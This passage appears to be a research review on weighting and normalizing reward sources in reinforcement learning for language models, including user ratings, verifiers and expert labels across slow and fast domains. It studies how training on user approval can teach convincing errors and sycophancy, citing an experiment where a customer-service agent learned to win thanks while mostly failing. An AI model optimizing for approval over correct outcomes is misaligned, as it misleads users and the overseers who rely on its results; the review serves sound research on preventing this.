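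The rewards also need comparable scales. In an experiment in *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) combined a reward model with a verifier scoring 0 or 1, and divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's. If user scores in the worked example were 20 times too large, the right answer would win only with a user weight below about 0.22.

### Weights that training cancels

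If a developer multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a positive number $\lambda$, GRPO's division by their standard deviation cancels it:

$$\frac{\lambda r_i - \text{mean}(\lambda r)}{\text{std}(\lambda r)} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Multiplying every reward for legal prompts by 0.1 therefore changes nothing. The developer has to either leave out the division or apply the weight after it. Applying the weight after the division has the same effect as weighting that prompt's part of the training loss.

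In *QoQ-Med*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a medical model on data including scans and heart recordings, and weighted each clinical domain after the division. In *DISCO Balances the Scales*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) left out the division so that their weights would keep their effect. But leaving it out can cause other problems. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. About 76% of its outputs had the right format with standard GRPO, and none did without the division.

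Weighting two reward sources for the same prompt still has an effect after the division, because it changes how the answers compare with one another. GDPO normalizes each reward separately before applying the weights, because standard GRPO can lose information by adding the rewards first. For example, if one of two answers earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earned one reward or two.

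In the worked example, if reward models score each answer by its average approval, separate normalization makes the users' 9-point preference and the experts' 50-point preference equal in size. The right answer then wins only if users have less than 50% of the weight, instead of less than 85% without normalization.

### When a smaller weight changes little

Even a correctly applied weight may not change behavior much if one reward is easier to earn. Liu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to hard competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25. By contrast, raising the weight on hearts at Meta clearly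 changed how many hearts users gave.

Making the easy reward depend on the hard one worked better. When GDPO gave the length reward only for correct answers, accuracy on the competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%. A developer could similarly count a thumbs-up only if an expert also approved the answer. If users and experts judge each answer independently, the right answer in the worked example would then earn the reward 54% of the time and the wrong one 25% of the time. However, when experts approve an answer, users are still more likely to give it a thumbs-up if it is wrong.

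### Estimating weights from outcomes

The most direct way to set a weight is to collect answers whose outcomes are known and measure how much more often users approved the right ones. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, did this for reward models in mathematics and programming. They set aside a fifth of the problems, introduced errors into half of the correct solutions, and counted how often the reward model approved wrong solutions ($\rho^+$) and rejected right ones ($\rho^-$). They then corrected each reward $r$ to

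$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

The denominator is Youden's index, which is the approval rate for right answers minus the approval rate for wrong ones. One reward model approved only 2% of wrong solutions to school mathematics problems but rejected 39% of right ones. Correcting for these errors raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. In programming, where the reward model approved 53% of wrong programs, the correction raised one model's accuracy from 9.0% to 10.5% and another's by only 0.1 percentage points.

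These results came from a version of GRPO that subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes $\rho^+$, so the correction only multiplies the rewards by a constant, about 1.7 in the mathematics example. This increases the weight of the rewards relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Comparing the correction with uncorrected training under a weaker penalty would show how much of the gain required estimating the error rates.

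The correction also gives noisier rewards more weight, the opposite of what a domain weight usually does. If the right answer led by only 5 points in a domain, the correction would multiply that domain's rewards by 20. El Mansouri and colleagues assume that the lead is positive. In the worked example it is −0.09, and the formula would turn a thumbs-up into about −3 and a thumbs-down into about +8. These rewards would be correct on average, but if the check rate were really 0.2, users would slightly favor the right answer and the correction would train the model toward the wrong answer.

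Finding out whether a small lead is positive or negative takes a lot of data. With 747 right and 747 wrong solutions, El Mansouri and colleagues could guarantee with 95% confidence only that their estimate was within about 11 points of the true lead. By a less cautious calculation, the worked example needs about 420 right and 420 wrong answers for an 80% chance of detecting that the lead is below zero. If one legal answer in ten is wrong, getting 420 wrong ones takes around 4,200 rated answers with known outcomes. Planting errors would reduce that number, but users may spot planted errors more easily than an assistant's own.

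### Uncertainty and influence

A developer without outcome data could train several reward models and give less weight to ratings where the models' predictions differ. El Mansouri and colleagues cite earlier methods that use such disagreement or penalize uncertain rewards. These methods can detect noise or a lack of data, but they can miss a shared bias, because if most users like the same convincing error, every reward model will confidently predict a thumbs-up.

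Another approach is to trace which ratings make a reward model worse on a small set of trusted labels. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimated how the loss on the trusted set, $L_{\text{val}}$, would change if a comparison $d$ counted slightly more in training:

$$\mathcal{I}(d) = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d)$$

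Here $\ell(d)$ is the loss on that comparison, $\nabla$ denotes a gradient, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive result means the comparison is harmful.

The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public data and switched some labels to favor long or sycophantic answers. Influence scores separated switched labels from the rest with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy. Other scoring methods, including the reward model's own uncertainty, reached about 0.6. In the original data, people judged 47 of the 100 comparisons ranked most harmful by influence score to be mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. But 38 of the 100 top-ranked comparisons were labeled correctly, so deleting all 100 would also discard good feedback.

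A developer could set domain weights by adding up the scores of the ratings in each domain and giving less weight to domains with harmful totals. As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough to detect the planted bias, but they have to resemble the training data. With a trusted set from another dataset, the AUC fell to 0.62, so trusted labels from programming may be of little use for evaluating ratings of legal advice.

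Min and colleagues also simulated a non-expert who gave the wrong weights to correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Influence scores based on an expert's labels helped correct these weights, and the non-expert then agreed with the expert on 15.8% more labels. These weights apply to an answer's qualities rather than its domain, which may suit user ratings better because one thumbs-up covers several qualities.

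### Filtering out ratings

Filtering is the simplest form of weighting, since it gives every rating a weight of 0 or 1. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) had small models do tasks for simulated users each day and trained them each night on the attempts that seemed to have satisfied the user. A separate model read the users' reactions and tried to tell approval from politeness.

In an online shop, where users knew whether the purchase was right, four of five runs stayed close for two weeks to a model trained on true outcomes. They then declined, even though few of the accepted attempts were failures. In a customer-service test, customers couldn't see the database that showed whether the agent had done what they asked. A filter can remove unclear ratings, but it can't supply information that users lack. The filter classified the customers' thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts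 it accepted were failures, and the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days.

Before any of this training, Kongsilp also compared the filter's verdicts with the true outcomes in different domains.

| Domain | Accepted after success | Accepted after failure | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 50% | 6% | +44 points |
| Airline | 6% | 30% | −24 points |

The same kind of feedback was useful in one domain and misleading in the other, although customers couldn't see the database in either. In some airline tasks the right answer was to refuse the request, which may explain part of the difference. The filter accepted only 34 conversations across all the domains, so the figures are rough. But they give some reason to measure how useful feedback is in each domain, instead of setting the domain's weight only by how late outcomes arrive.

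### Training recipes with different rewards

Developers already use different rewards for different domains, usually because a verifier can't score an open-ended answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open ones beat either alone. *CARE-RL* (Zhang, Wu and Lu, 2026) used answer matching for mathematics, rules for instruction following and a reward model for chat. The full method, which also limits how far training in one domain can undo what was learned in another, beat the strongest alternative by about one point on average.

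Yin and colleagues tested the choice of reward more directly. They used several methods to train a four-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts, then measured its accuracy in mathematics and how often another AI model preferred its answers on open-ended requests.

| Training prompts and reward | Mathematics | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics with a verifier | 79.8% | 29.9% |
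| Half mathematics with a verifier, half chat with a reward model | 81.0% | 46.5% |
| The same prompts, all with the reward model | 78.6% | 54.0% |
| Chat with the reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Using a verifier instead of the reward model for the mathematics half raised the mathematics score by only 2.4 points and lowered the score on open-ended requests by 7.5 points. The reward model was therefore nearly as useful as a verifier for improving mathematics, even though it had learned from preferences. This counts against the idea that preference-based rewards always favor plausible errors. But the reward model wasn't a model of early user ratings, and the open-ended score measures what an AI judge likes, so a convincing wrong answer could raise it.

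Training on one domain at a time avoids having to choose weights for a mixture. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) begins with human feedback, then uses verifiable rewards for instruction following, mathematics, programming and software engineering. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that later stages rarely harm earlier skills, and they repair losses by having the model learn from its best earlier versions. Order can still matter. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training on mathematics after chat lowered the open-ended score from 61.2% to 52.2%. If training starts with user ratings, later verifiable stages might also correct bad habits in programming but leave them in law, which has no such stage.

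### Mixed domains and scarce validation data

A safe average check rate can hide a problem within a domain, just as it can across users. Suppose 70% of ratings on medical answers have a check rate of 0.05 and the other 30% have a check rate of 0.9. With the approval rates from the worked example, the right answer leads by about 14 points overall but trails by 14.5 points on the answers that users rarely check.

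Weights finer than one per domain would help. Dai and colleagues group similar questions within each domain, and Zhou and colleagues adjust the weight of each prompt. But both methods give more weight to rare domains and questions with low rewards, so the weights reflect where a model needs more practice rather than which rewards to trust. If anxious patients rate every answer harshly, such a method could give their ratings more weight. To correct for latency, a developer would need to predict whether the user could have checked each answer. Smaller groups also leave fewer known outcomes for estimating each weight.

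Known outcomes are already scarcest in slow domains, where developers most need them. A cautious weight can reduce this problem. User ratings can't put the right answer more than 100 points behind, so if experts put it $E$ points ahead (as a fraction of 100), the right answer wins whenever

$$w < \frac{E}{1+E}$$

When experts favor a response by 50 points, user ratings weighted below one third cannot reverse that preference, however misleading they are. When experts favor it by only 10 points, the limit is about 9%. Below these limits, the developer only has to validate the expert ratings, though that may also depend on outcomes that arrive late.

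### Neglecting the slow domains

Reducing the weight on slow domains without adding another reward could shift learning toward fast ones. Suppose half the prompts are legal and half are about programming, and both halves would otherwise contribute equally to training. A weight of 0.1 on the legal half reduces its contribution to about 9% of the total. The assistant would learn fewer convincing legal errors, but also less about law.

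Kongsilp's experiment shows how uneven training can affect other domains even when every reward is correct. The larger customer-service model trained on true outcomes got about three quarters of its accepted attempts from airline tasks. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, but retail fell from 11% to 6%, and telecom, which it never trained on, fell from 32% to 10%. The experiment had only three runs, and the retail change was within the noise. Yin and colleagues found the opposite in their larger model, where training only on mathematics also improved open-ended answers, though much less than training on chat did.

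Raising the weight on a neglected domain helps only if its reward is reliable. Zhou and colleagues compared three formulas for favoring rare domains when one domain supplied 75% of the prompts. The mildest formula, which gave a rare domain about three times the weight of the common one, had the best average accuracy. The other two gave it about nine times the weight. All the rewards were based on known answers, so the stronger formulas did worse even without misleading ratings. In law, a developer who cuts the weight on user ratings could shift that weight to expert labels, so that the assistant still learns as much from legal prompts.
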